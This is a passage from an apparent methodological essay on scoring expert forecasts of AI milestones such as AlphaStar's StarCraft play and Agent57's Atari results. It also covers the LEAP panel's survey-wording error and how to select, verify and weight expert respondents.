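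One person can read a milestone's wording and decide whether it has been met, or a panel of experts can vote on it. Investigators can also ask forecasters to predict how a panel will vote, and then score the predictions against the vote.

### The StarCraft milestone

The 2016 survey asked when an AI would be able to beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time, "given a video of the screen". The median answers were a 10% chance within two years, 50% within five and 90% within ten. As in AI Impacts' other questions, a milestone counted as "feasible" if a leading lab could achieve it within a year.

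AlphaStar did not meet the milestone as worded, because it received a list of units rather than a video of the screen. DeepMind later added a camera restriction, but this only limited which part of the map AlphaStar received detailed information about. AlphaStar's ladder ratings were also below TLO's, which makes it doubtful that it could have beaten the best players half the time.

The definition of "feasible" makes a firm "no" harder to defend. DeepMind already had programs that played Atari games from screen images, so perhaps it could have built one for StarCraft within a year. Nobody outside the company could know whether that was possible, or whether another year of training would have made AlphaStar strong enough.

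Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, thought AI was close to the StarCraft milestone but knew of nobody who had met it exactly as stated. Levermore (2023), then at the research group Rethink Priorities, gave verdicts on all 32 of the survey's narrow tasks. Two days after publishing them, he changed his mind about two: StarCraft and a task that required an AI to explain its own play in a game. His table now lists StarCraft as not met and the explanation task as met, so he presumably judged both the other way at first.

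### What a changed verdict does to the score

Levermore used the Brier score to measure how accurate the experts had been. If a forecaster gives an event probability p, the score for that forecast is

(p − o)²

where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the average over all forecasts, and lower is better. A forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Picking probabilities at random gives about 0.33.

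Levermore had to turn the experts' dates into probabilities. He was writing six and a half years after the survey, and "feasible" allows a lab a year to do the work, so he looked up what the median expert had forecast for five and a half years and checked whether anyone had publicly met the milestone by February 2023. He used the highest of the three probabilities whose forecast date fell within those five and a half years, or 10% if none did. He acknowledges that this rounding penalises the experts unfairly. An expert who gave a 10% chance at three years and 50% at ten probably had a number between them in mind for five and a half.

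Levermore's two changes raised the experts' score from 0.19 to 0.21. The whole increase came from the explanation task. The experts had given it a 10% chance, so its score rose from 0.01 to 0.81 when he decided that an AI could do it. Changing the StarCraft verdict had no effect because the experts had given it a 50% chance at five years, which scores 0.25 whether the answer is yes or no.

Anyone can repeat this calculation from his table. The last two rows below show what would happen if he also reversed two verdicts that other people have questioned:

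| Verdicts | Milestones met | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| As first published | 10 | 0.188 |
| StarCraft changed to "not met" | 9 | 0.188 |
| Explanation task also changed to "met" (current version) | 10 | 0.213 |
| Atari also changed to "met" | 11 | 0.238 |
| High-school essay also changed to "met" | 12 | 0.263 |

Levermore concluded that the experts had done fairly well, and that readers should trust their remaining forecasts slightly more. But changing two arguable verdicts would make their score worse than that of someone who said 50% every time. He acknowledged how subjective the verdicts were, and gave a 90% confidence interval of seven to 15 milestones met.

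Levermore's verdict on the essay milestone depended on his rule that a lab must have met the milestone publicly. The task was to write an essay for a high-school history class that would get high grades and pass plagiarism detectors. One reader objected that ChatGPT could already do this. Another had a history teacher mark a ChatGPT essay, and she gave it five out of nine, a good pass but not a high grade. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Levermore thought that it met the wording and probably could have done so in February. He didn't change the verdict, because nobody outside the company could have seen it then. This followed his rule, but the survey had asked what a lab *could* do.

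The StarCraft verdict will matter more in a later scoring. The experts gave the milestone a 90% chance of being met by the summer of 2026. With the extra year, anyone applying the same method in the summer of 2027 would give them a score of 0.01 if the verdict is "yes" and 0.81 if it is "no".

### What "all Atari games" covers

The Atari milestone was to "outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using no game specific knowledge". In 2020, DeepMind announced that its program Agent57 had beaten a human baseline on all 57 games in the usual benchmark. Grace checked whether this result met the milestone as worded.

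Grace found that for at least 49 games the baseline came from a professional games tester. This is a rather low standard, since the tester had about two hours to practise each game, and she easily found higher scores online for a few of them. But the milestone was defined in terms of testers rather than champions. As far as she could tell, Agent57 also used no game-specific knowledge, though she said she did not know the technical details well.

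"All Atari games" was harder to interpret, because there are hundreds of games for the Atari 2600 console alone and more for Atari's other machines. Grace thought respondents had probably meant either the 57 benchmark games or all Atari 2600 games. For the wider reading, she looked at how researchers had built the benchmark. They started from 381 games listed on Wikipedia in 2012, found 123 that met conditions such as having a single-player mode, and picked 50 of those at random. She reasoned that a program that plays a random selection well can probably play the rest.

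Grace's argument is strong for the 123 games. If six or more of them were beyond a program's abilities, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of those more than 95% of the time. But this assumes that researchers developed the program without knowing which games it would play. They had been working on the same 57 for about eight years, and may have favoured methods that suit those games. Grace considered this objection, and thought a different set would probably take a leading lab no more than another year.

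She therefore judged it more likely than not that the milestone was feasible in 2020. The median expert had given it only a 10% chance of being feasible by 2021, although just 19 people answered that version of the question. Levermore's table lists the same milestone as not met in 2023.

The two verdicts do not necessarily contradict each other. Grace asked whether a lab could beat the testers on all the games within a year, while Levermore asked whether one had publicly done it, and success on 57 games does not count as success on hundreds. Both readings are defensible, but the experts' score for this forecast is 0.81 under Grace's and 0.01 under Levermore's.

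### Letting a panel decide

A panel can decide instead when a milestone's wording is too broad for a single judge to check. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and score forecasts, runs a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to "superforecasters", people with a record of very accurate forecasts.

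LEAP avoids a vote where it can. For a question about scores on a mathematics benchmark, the institute will use the results that the benchmark's developer publishes. If there are no credible results, it will consult at least three experts from outside the panel. It also has written rules for cases where the developer changes the problems or a model has seen them in training.

The question on general AI progress has no such record to check. It describes three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. AI is a capable assistant in "slow progress", an effective collaborator in "moderate progress", and able to compete with and surpass the best human minds in "rapid progress". Each description is several paragraphs long and covers research, software, novels, music, cars and household robots. In December 2030 the institute will ask the panel, "Which scenario best matches the level of AI capabilities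 progress to date?"

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports more recent forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Experts and superforecasters first estimated the chance that more than half of LEAP panelists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median was 80% for both groups. They then estimated the year in which panelists would reach this agreement, assuming they did so before 2100. The median was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Under the same assumption, the median expert gave a 25% chance of agreement by the end of 2039 and a 75% chance by the end of 2065.

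Reporting that experts expect AGI by 2050 leaves out the condition. An expert who gave the median answer to both questions would put the chance of a majority by 2050 at only 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and that chance would reach 50% some time between 2050 and 2065. These are also chances that a panel will *agree* that AGI exists, so an expert who expects the panel to be easily impressed should give an earlier date than one who has the same view of the technology but expects the panel to be hard to please.

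### How 23% of a panel became a 23% chance

The institute made a similar mistake with its own question on general AI progress. It had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each description in 2030, and the experts' average answer for "rapid progress" was 23%. Murphy and colleagues originally reported this figure as the average expert's probability that the world would most closely match that description.

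The LEAP survey report mixed up three questions, and one person with consistent beliefs can give a different answer to each. Yarrow Bouchard, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the problem. The blogger titotal then worked out why it matters in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

Suppose somebody thinks that rapid progress is 23% likely. They also think there is a 90% chance that most panelists will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Their probability of a majority for "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

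To predict a share of the panel, they have to think about numbers of votes. In titotal's example, 49 of 57 panelists will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 13 if it isn't. LEAP scores this kind of answer by its squared error, so the best answer is the average number of votes over both possibilities, weighted by how likely each one is. That is 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13, or about 21 votes. (titotal gives 20, which seems to be a slip.)

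| Question | This person's answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 23% |
| How likely is it that most panelists will choose "rapid"? | 36% |
| What share of panelists will choose "rapid"? | 37% |

The same example shows how badly the reported figure could mislead. Thirteen of 57 is already 23%, so an expert who expected those numbers of votes and answered 23% would think that rapid progress had almost no chance. An expert who gave the same answer but trusted every panelist to judge correctly would think it had a 23% chance. The published answers do not show what experts assumed about the panel.

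After discussing the problem with titotal, the institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid description. But it's still unclear which question respondents thought they were answering. One respondent, the superforecaster David Mathers, said he had misread the question, and titotal thinks many others probably did too. The full question takes up more than three pages, and the long descriptions aren't followed by a reminder of what is being asked.

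The institute defended asking panelists to predict the panel's vote. It argued that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, so nobody could objectively score a forecast of "rapid progress", whereas a vote gives a definite number. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, added that a panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still usefully predict what his colleagues will say. He also said the error had little effect on the report's five main findings. titotal accepted that the error did not invalidate the rest of the report, but considered the affected question one of its key questions because few of the 18 covered AI progress in general.

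### Certain of the facts and still at 50%

Karger's defence works if the aim is to find out who can predict the panel's vote, but it is weaker if readers want to know what experts believe about AI, because such predictions reflect both uncertainty about AI and disagreement about what words mean.

Suppose a forecaster knows exactly what AI will be able to do in December 2030. No freelance programmer can outperform it, and it does years of research in weeks, which matches the "rapid" description. But household robots still need occasional human help, which matches the "slow" one. She expects half the panel to choose "rapid" because they care most about software and research, and the other half to choose "moderate" as a compromise. Her best answer for "rapid" is therefore 50%, even though she is certain about the technology.

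Suppose another forecaster has no idea what will happen. He thinks AI is equally likely to match the rapid description in every respect, in which case the whole panel will choose it, or to stall, in which case nobody will. His average is also 50%. Both forecasters will get the same score in 2030 because they gave the same answer, so the scores can't be used to tell which of them knew what would happen.

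Asking whether a majority will agree, as in the AGI question, does not solve this. If each of 339 panelists is equally likely to vote either way, the chance of a majority is 50%, however much the forecaster knows about AI. If each instead has a 53% chance of agreeing, and they decide independently, the chance of a majority rises to about 87%. A few panelists reading the definition more generously could therefore bring the official arrival of AGI forward without any change in AI.

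titotal suggests asking people for their own probability of each description, and then asking separately how the panel will vote. Only the answers about the vote can be scored, but the others show what people think. A later survey by some of the same researchers, which Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) describe in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, did ask for respondents' own probabilities of very similar scenarios. The average economist gave a 61.4% chance of moderate or rapid progress. This number is much easier to interpret, though it still refers to whichever description fits best. Bouchard thinks even the slow description is far too optimistic, and somebody who agrees has no lower option to choose.

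### Choosing a procedure

A single judge's verdicts are the easiest to check. Levermore published his beside the forecasts, so readers can see which ones affect the score and substitute their own. A panel's vote is harder to check. If 40% choose "rapid", the number doesn't show whether the others were unimpressed by the research or by the robots. LEAP asks for written reasons with its forecasts, and having them for the votes would help too.

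A panel is less sensitive to one person changing their mind. If one of 339 panelists does so, the share moves by 0.3 percentage points, whereas one changed verdict by Levermore raised the experts' score by about an eighth. But averaging does not help if the panelists misunderstand the question in the same way, and it may not help if they misunderstand it in opposite ways. Murphy and colleagues had to drop a question about AI in schools from their analysis because respondents interpreted it in opposing ways, despite extensive vetting.

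Panels are the most vulnerable to drift, because both their members and what those members mean by a term can change before the vote. If LEAP's panel has changed significantly by 2030, or no longer exists, the institute will recruit one with the same mix: 40% computer science, 35% policy, 15% industry and 10% economics. This preserves the balance of fields but not the people or their standards. Drift is a much greater problem for a vote that may take place in 2050, because the institute has so far planned LEAP's surveys only through 2028.

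Definitions can limit how much the standard for a milestone drifts. LEAP's AGI question requires a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The question fixes the human standard at 2025 performance, so the bar doesn't rise if people get better at their jobs with AI's help. But a footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary describes AGI as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system could easily beat the 90th percentile without beating the top human, so the two descriptions could give dates years apart.

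Two or three judges working independently seem better than a large panel for a milestone like the one in StarCraft, where there are replays and published details of the program. They could give a verdict on each part of the milestone's wording: the opponents, the win rate, the video input, and whether a lab could have done it within a year. Readers could then see where the judges disagree. A large panel makes more sense for something like AGI, which can't be settled from a single record.

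Investigators could also measure a panel's drift directly by asking panelists, both today and at the final vote, whether the AlphaStar of December 2018 played at the level of the best humans. The games will not have changed, so if the share saying yes rises from 40% to 60%, either the panel has different members or its members now mean something different by "the level of the best humans".

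## Who counts as an expert and how to measure it

If a panel's verdict on the same eleven games can depend on who is on the panel, the investigator has to choose respondents carefully. Korzekwa asked his respondents to rate their expertise in StarCraft II and in AI, but not their skill at judging a player's strength from replays, which matters just as much.

### What players know and what engineers know

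A professional StarCraft player can tell whether a human could have made a particular move. Someone who built or studied the agent can say what input it received and how it was trained. But neither can necessarily estimate from watching five games how the agent would do in the next hundred.

People who follow the game closely can be wrong about how the program works. In a discussion on the StarCraft site TL.net, *AlphaStar reaches GM in all three races* (2019), one member thought AlphaStar saw simplified pictures of the game, with one image for buildings and another for enemies. Another member pointed out that it received unit data.

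Some questions require knowledge of both engineering and the game. DeepMind limited the ladder version to 22 "agent actions" per five seconds, or 264 per minute. A professional may think this is modest without knowing that one agent action can combine a selection, an ability and a target, which the game counts as up to three actions. The limit is therefore as high as 792 actions per minute (APM) by the game's count. An engineer can explain this conversion, but a strong player is needed to judge whether anyone could carry out that many useful commands.

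These are the main kinds of expertise that Korzekwa's questions call for:

| Question | Expertise needed | What the respondent has to know |
|---|---|---|
| How fair were the matches? | Game and AI | What human hands can do, and what AlphaStar could see |
| How does AlphaStar compare with the best humans? | Judging strength | How it would do against players it never met |
| How does its micro compare? | Game | How well top players control units in battle |
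| What decided the matches against MaNa? | Game and judging strength | Which moments turned each game, and why |
| When will an agent win from screen pixels at human speed? | AI and game | How hard it is to learn from pixels, and how good such an agent must be |
| How good a benchmark is AlphaStar for AI progress? | AI | Whether its methods would work elsewhere |

### Are the best players the best judges?

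The argument for asking top players about AlphaStar's level is that recognising a mistake requires knowing a better move. A weaker player may see that AlphaStar won a battle but miss that a top player like Serral would have avoided the battle. Top players also know the humans AlphaStar is being compared with, often from playing against them.

But a spectator has time to look and can see things that are hidden from a player during a game. Korzekwa describes how Lowko, a Dutch commentator ranked in the top 2% of players but well below professional level, noticed an opponent on the ladder behaving oddly near the end of a match. When he watched the replay, he saw that the opponent had never used control groups, the keyboard shortcuts that strong players rely on to select units. He concluded that he had probably played AlphaStar.

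TechRadar's *OpenAI o3 checkmates Grok in a chess showdown* describes Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked chess player, commentating on the final of a tournament between language models in August 2025. After watching them play, he put xAI's Grok 4 at about 800 Elo and OpenAI's o3 at about 1200, according to The Independent's *Grok vs OpenAI*. The organisers also had the models play more than 40 games per pairing, and Chessdom gives the resulting estimates of their human-equivalent ratings as 1395 for Grok 4 and 1686 for o3.

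Carlsen ranked the models in the same order, but his estimates were about 600 and 500 points below the organisers' figures. He may have been right about the games he saw, since Grok played erratically in the final. The organisers' figures could also be too high, because they come from games between models, not against people. Still, the gap suggests that even the best player's estimate from a few games can be off by hundreds of points. A survey should therefore ask for a range as well as a single number.

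Nobody seems to have tested how well ordinary players judge games above their own level. The closest evidence comes from *Forecasts of relative performance in tournaments* (Park and Santos-Pinto, 2010), in which chess and poker players predicted their own final rank. Both groups were too optimistic, and the stronger chess players made better forecasts. This gives some support to asking strong players, but forecasting your own result is rather different from judging a stranger's play.

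An investigator could directly test how well respondents judge playing strength by showing them 20 ladder replays with the names and ratings removed and asking them to estimate each player's rating. Their average errors would show who judges well, and whether respondents rated 4,000 can tell a 5,500 player from a 6,500 player. The test would not show whether respondents can judge a machine, which may make mistakes that no human at its level would make.

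Professionals may also find machines hard to judge. Vanessa Volz, an AI researcher quoted in Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1*, noted that AlphaStar sometimes used a strategy its opponent did not know, such as building unusually many of one unit, so it was unclear whether AlphaStar had out-thought the human or only surprised him. A professional watching the replay has the same difficulty, because an odd move could be a mistake or a good idea that no human has tried. Diego Schwimer, who plays professionally as Kelazhur, said AlphaStar's unusual play made him question how much of the game professionals had explored.

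Top players may also have a stake in the verdict. A professional who has just lost to the program might prefer to think that it cheated or that nobody could have beaten it, and others may worry about how strong programs will affect their sport. The engineers have a stake too, because a favourable verdict makes their work look more important.

Some of the professional players quoted on AlphaStar had also advised its developer, DeepMind. The company set the ladder version's speed limits with TLO and lists him as a member of the AlphaStar team. Its announcement quotes him as saying that playing AlphaStar "feels very fair". It also quotes MaNa and Kelazhur and thanks both for their advice. These quotes may therefore not be independent verdicts, although MaNa did say he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses.

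Excluding advisers would lose people who know the agent unusually well. It makes more sense to ask every respondent whether they have worked with or been paid by the developer, and to report separately the answers of those who have. TLO helped choose AlphaStar's speed limits, so his opinion of them is his least independent. His opinion of whether AlphaStar defends well is less affected by that work.

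### How well reputation predicts accuracy

Investigators often find experts by asking people in a field to name those they respect. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler warn that a person can reason impeccably without performing any better, and give the example of an astrologer who talks consistently and perhaps eloquently about the planets.

*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested whether reputation predicts accuracy with 123 experts in fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity. The six workshops, held in Australia and New Zealand, each had 13 to 25 people, ranging from relative novices to experts with decades of experience.

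The participants briefly described their training and experience. Each then privately rated, from 0 to 10, how well everyone in the group, including themselves, would do on a set of test questions. The five to ten questions were about facts that the investigators could check, for example from experimental results not yet published. For each question, participants gave a lowest and highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contained the truth. They then saw one another's answers, discussed them in most workshops, and answered again in private.

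Participants agreed closely about who was expert. People's scores for their own expertise had a correlation of 0.85 with the average scores from their peers, where 1 is a perfect correlation. This held even in workshops where most people had just met and had only a one-minute introduction to judge by. Peers also gave higher scores to people with more years of experience, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.84.

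Those peer scores were poor predictors of accuracy. Burgman and colleagues measured each person's average error, so a strongly negative correlation between peer score and error would mean that people with higher scores tended to be more accurate. The correlation ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 across the six workshops in the first round, and from −0.47 to 0.12 in the second. None of the 12 correlations was statistically significant.

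Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to find the accurate experts is to test them, which is a little stronger than their data support. With 13 to 25 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to 0.55 to be significant, so a single workshop could easily miss a modest relationship. The pooled correlation across the six second-round results is about −0.18, just short of significance. This is in the expected direction, but reputation would account for only about 3% of the variation in accuracy. Five to ten questions also measure accuracy rather imprecisely, which makes any real relationship look weaker.

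The experts' average accuracy rose in every workshop after they saw and discussed one another's first answers. After the discussion, the group's average answer was about as good as the most highly regarded person's first answer, or better. Some of the group's advantage may come from the discussion, since that person's first answer was given before it.

Unlike experts in these fields, a StarCraft player finds out within minutes whether a strategy worked. Burgman and colleagues note that experts such as weather forecasters improve when they get quick, clear feedback. Reputation among players should therefore be a better guide to who plays well than it is in those fields. But nobody gets the same feedback on whether AlphaStar was better than the best humans, so a player's reputation may still be a poor guide to how well they judge that.

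### How well players know their own level

Korzekwa had to rely on his respondents to know their own level. Chess players should find this easy, because chess organisations publish a rating for every tournament player. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* (Heck, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 3,388 rated players from 22 countries, who had played in tournaments for an average of 18.8 years.

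On average, these players said their true ability was 89 Elo points above their rating. By Elo's formula, a player with an 89-point lead should score about 63% against the lower-rated opponent. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don’t Dent Positive Self-Assessments*, about 60% of players thought their rating was too low, four times as many as thought it was too high.

Some of the overconfident players could have been right, because a rating lags behind the ability of a player who is improving quickly. Heck and colleagues therefore checked the ratings again a year later. Only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they said they deserved.

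Low-rated players overestimated their ability the most, while top-rated players were about right. An investigator could still use self-ratings to rank people if everybody overestimated by the same amount, but these uneven errors distort the gaps between players. If a player rated 1,400 claims 1,600 and a player rated 2,200 claims 2,200, the real gap of 800 points shrinks to 600, and the investigator will underestimate how much more the stronger player knows. Some of the overestimation among low-rated players may be a statistical effect, since they will include some who are having an unusually bad run.

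A self-rating out of 10 is even less precise because it has no agreed unit. Somebody who beats all their friends at StarCraft might choose 8, while a Grandmaster who regularly loses to professionals might choose 6. The averages in Korzekwa's survey therefore don't show how much his respondents knew. Self-ratings may be especially unreliable among people who have learned a little. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?* describes research by Sanchez and Dunning showing that complete beginners are not overconfident but become strikingly so after a little experience. Someone who had spent a week reading arguments about AlphaStar might overrate their knowledge in the same way.

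### Choosing a measure

A league or Elo-type rating is the best available measure of playing strength. David Choi, who worked on AlphaStar at DeepMind, shows in his 2020 master's thesis that StarCraft ladder ratings predict results well. For players rated above 6,000, the share of games won was close to the share predicted from the difference in ratings. But a rating doesn't measure whether a player knows how AlphaStar worked.

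| Measure | What it is good for | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating from 1 to 10 | Quick, and works for any subject | People use different standards, and weaker players tend to overrate themselves |
| League or Elo-type rating | Measuring current playing strength | Does not cover knowledge of AI or skill at judging others |
| Years of play | Showing how long someone has known the game | Practice does not guarantee skill |
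| Nomination by peers | Finding people the investigator has not heard of | May measure reputation more than accuracy |
| Short knowledge test | Measuring exactly the knowledge a question needs | Somebody has to write good questions, and respondents can look up the answers |

Knowledge of AI has no ranking like a game's ladder, so a short test is probably the best substitute. It could include questions on whether AlphaStar received pixels or unit data in December 2018, which races it could play, and whether it kept learning during the match with MaNa. Tests can also replace a missing game rating. PsyPost's *Pattern recognition drives early chess skill development* describes a study in which researchers used ten chess puzzles to estimate the Elo of amateur players who had no official rating.

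Ten questions give only a rough score. A person who knows the answers to 70% of the questions the investigator might have asked will score between 5 and 9 about 92% of the time. The score is precise enough to distinguish someone who knows the system from someone who is guessing, but not to rank two people who score 6 and 8.

Lee et al. (2012) use a statistical model to infer people's relative expertise from the pattern of their answers, without self-ratings or an answer key. This may help when the investigator doesn't know the right answers, but it would be risky for AlphaStar. If most respondents had picked up the same mistaken belief online, the model might count it as knowledge.

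For a survey like Korzekwa's, it would be sensible to ask for the respondent's highest league, add three or four questions about the agent, and keep the self-rating as a supplement. The investigator can then report the answers of players and AI specialists separately before deciding how to turn any of these measures into weights.

### When the experts fit on one list

Each region's Grandmaster league has only 200 places, according to Nethaera's *Grandmaster League Preview and FAQ* on Blizzard's site, so the whole population can be listed, unlike in most surveys. There are even fewer engineers. DeepMind named 42 members of the AlphaStar team, including TLO, in its announcement.

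The list of Grandmasters keeps changing. Blizzard's *Patch 3.4* describes a system that ranks the league purely by rating, demotes the bottom 5% and promotes new players every day. An investigator should therefore define the population by date, for example everyone in the European Grandmaster league on the day of DeepMind's broadcast.

A ladder also lists accounts, and one person may have several. A tournament for the original StarCraft counted only each player's highest-ranked account, according to Liquipedia's *ICCup Ladder Main Event 1/Ladder*. A list taken from the European ladder in the summer of 2019 would also have needed a check for AI accounts, because some accounts that players suspected of being AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster.

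With such a small population, 50 answers are more informative than usual. If n people reply at random from a population of only N, we multiply the typical sampling error (or standard error), √(p(1 − p)/n), by

√((N − n)/(N − 1))

This factor is called the finite-population correction. With 50 answers from 200 players, it is √(150/199), or about 0.87. If opinion is evenly divided, the correction reduces the standard error from 7.1 percentage points to 6.1, and the 95% margin of error from about 14 points to 12. That is as precise as about 66 answers from a very large population. If all 200 players reply, the correction is zero because no answers are missing.

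The correction applies only if the investigator wants to know what those 200 people think. An investigator who wants to draw conclusions about top players in general, including next year's Grandmasters, should leave it out.

### Why refusals matter more than sample size

The formula assumes that chance alone decides who replies, but players angry about AlphaStar may be more willing to fill in a form about it. Suppose the 200 Grandmasters are evenly split over whether the December matches were fair. A third of those who think the matches were unfair reply, but only a sixth of the others do. About 33 players answer "unfair" and 17 answer "fair", so the investigator reports that two-thirds of Grandmasters thought the matches were unfair.

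That is about 17 points too high, more than the 12-point margin of error. If both groups become twice as likely to reply, the investigator gets 100 answers, and two-thirds of them are still "unfair". The margin shrinks to about 7 points, so the wrong result looks more certain.

Suppose instead that the investigator assumes nothing about the people who didn't reply. If 30 of the 50 respondents say "unfair", the share among all 200 people could be from 15%, if none of the other 150 agree, to 90%, if all of them do.

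The investigator would do better to pick 70 Grandmasters at random and work on persuading them to reply, with payment, reminders and perhaps an invitation from a player they know. If 50 of the 70 reply and 30 say "unfair", the share among all 70 must be between 43% and 71%. Sampling error widens that range, but the investigator has still learned much more from the same number of answers. The ladder also shows each player's rating, so the investigator can check whether those who refused were stronger or weaker than those who replied.

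Only one of the 124 participants in Burgman and colleagues' workshops refused to have their estimates included. But the participants had already agreed to attend a workshop in their own field, whereas a professional player who gets a message from a stranger has much less reason to take part.

### Checking accounts without revealing names

A survey that pays Grandmasters may attract people who falsely claim to be Grandmasters, so the investigator needs to verify respondents' status. Players may also want to stay anonymous, especially if they are criticising a company that could hire them as advisers. The investigator only needs to know that a respondent controls an account on the list, not which one.

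One solution is to divide the work between two people. A tournament organiser, for example, could send a random single-use code to each account on the list through the game's own messages, and keep no record of which account got which code. Only the investigator would see the answers, and would not know who gave them. A player could still give the code to somebody else, and the organiser would have to send reminders to everyone because nobody would know who had replied. To remind only the players who had not replied, the organiser could instead keep the record until the survey closes and then delete it.

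Scrambling account names is not enough, because the list has only 200 names and anyone who knows the method can scramble them all and look for matches.

Exact ratings can also identify people. Blizzard's *StarCraft II Top 200*, an early list for North America, gives each player's name, wins and losses. Anyone with that list could identify a respondent who reported 462 wins and 182 losses as SeleCT, the first-place player. The organiser could instead send a separate batch of codes to each group of 50 ranks, so the investigator learns only each respondent's group.

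Combining even broad categories can identify a respondent. If the published data include an answer from a Finnish Zerg player in the top 50, most StarCraft fans will guess it came from Serral.

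## How to weight answers by expertise

Once investigators have measured each respondent's expertise, they can let the better-informed answers count for more in the average. If respondent i gives the answer xᵢ and has the expertise weight wᵢ, the weighted mean is

Σwᵢxᵢ / Σwᵢ

If all the weights are equal, this is the plain mean. Korzekwa used his respondents' self-ratings as weights, and the average importance ratings hardly changed. A short calculation shows why this is common.

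### Why weighting often changes little

The weighted mean equals the average of the products wᵢxᵢ divided by the average weight. Subtracting the plain mean leaves

weighted mean − plain mean = (average of wx − average of w × average of x) / average of w

The expression in brackets is the covariance of weight and answer, which is the correlation between them (r) times their two standard deviations. The difference is therefore

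r × CV × s

where s is the standard deviation of the answers, and CV is the coefficient of variation of the weights, or their standard deviation divided by their average.

Suppose expertise and answers have a correlation of 0.2, the weights have a coefficient of variation of 0.5, and the answers have a standard deviation of one scale point. Weighting then moves the mean by 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.1 points, a shift few readers would notice on a chart.

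These values are plausible for the AlphaStar survey, though nobody can check them without the individual responses. Importance ratings ran from 1 to 5, so a standard deviation of 1 is reasonable. To move a mean by 0.3 points, the correlation would have to be 0.6. In a sample of 20, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.2 in either direction. The stable averages are therefore evidence that experts and non-experts did not give very different ratings, but they can't distinguish a modest difference from none.

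### The price of unequal weights

When a few people carry much of the weight, their individual errors do too. The statistician Leslie Kish measured this with an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted answers that would give an equally precise mean. If all answers vary independently and by the same amount, it is

(Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ² = n / (1 + CV²)

If the expertise weights have a coefficient of variation (CV) of 0.5, 20 respondents give an effective sample size of 20/1.25, or 16, and the margin of error grows by about 12%.

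How an investigator combines two self-ratings also matters. Suppose Korzekwa's 20 respondents had a standard deviation of 2.5 on each rating, and that knowing StarCraft was unrelated to knowing AI. They would count as about 18 equally weighted respondents if he added the ratings, and about 12 if he multiplied them. Adding treats someone who rates themselves 10 and 0 the same as someone who chooses 5 twice, while multiplying gives the first person no weight. Multiplying makes some sense for a question such as fairness, which requires knowledge of both subjects, but it reduces the effective sample size more.

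### Two years or almost four

In the survey, the median forecast for when an AI would clearly beat the best humans at human speed was two years, and the expertise-weighted mean was a little under four. The gap doesn't measure the effect of weighting, because the unweighted figure is a median rather than a mean.

Suppose 18 respondents answered two years, and the other two gave the same much longer forecast. All three of these cases fit the published figures:

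| Long forecast | Weight of each long forecaster, relative to the others | Plain mean | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.6 | 2.8 years | 3.8 years |
| 20 years | 1 | 3.8 years | 3.8 years |
| 40 years | 0.45 | 5.8 years | 3.8 years |

Weighting added a year in the first case, changed nothing in the second and subtracted two years in the third. The median is two years in all three cases. Korzekwa could have resolved the question by also publishing the unweighted mean.

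Weighting can shift the mean forecast more than the mean rating because forecasts are more spread out. In the second case, the forecasts have a standard deviation of 5.4 years, so a correlation of 0.2 and a CV of 0.5 would shift the mean by half a year. Extreme answers are also a reason to prefer the median for forecasts. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) finds that the errors in experts' single-number forecasts seem to have very fat tails, meaning that huge errors are fairly common. His simulations show that averages of such forecasts may not stabilize as more people reply.

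### Equal weights and cut-offs

Averaging is useful because individual errors cancel, as Huang, Broomell and Golman explain in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*. An advantage of equal weights is that the investigator doesn't need to know who makes the larger errors.

Even knowing exactly how accurate each respondent is may not help much. Suppose half the respondents have twice the error variance of the other half, and all their errors are independent. The best weights are inversely proportional to the variances, so each answer from the better half counts double. Compared with equal weights, this reduces the typical error of the average by only 6%. Giving the double weight to the worse half by mistake raises the error by 15%. Weighting helps more when the differences are very large. If the worse half has ten times the error variance, the best weights reduce the error by 43%.

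Recent evidence broadly fits this pattern. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026) tests ways of combining economists' inflation forecasts and describes the equal-weight average as "difficult to outperform in practice". *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) combines answers from several language models and finds that equal averaging is competitive when all the models are strong, but fragile when unreliable ones are included.

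The simplest way to deal with unreliable respondents is a cut-off, which gives a weight of 1 to everyone who has demonstrated their expertise and 0 to everyone else. For the AlphaStar survey, this might mean admitting only Grandmasters who can also answer eight of ten questions about how the agent worked. The effective sample size is the number of people admitted, which in a sample like Korzekwa's could easily be zero. More people would pass a cut-off based on self-ratings, but it would select them for confidence rather than demonstrated expertise.

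### Cooke's classical model

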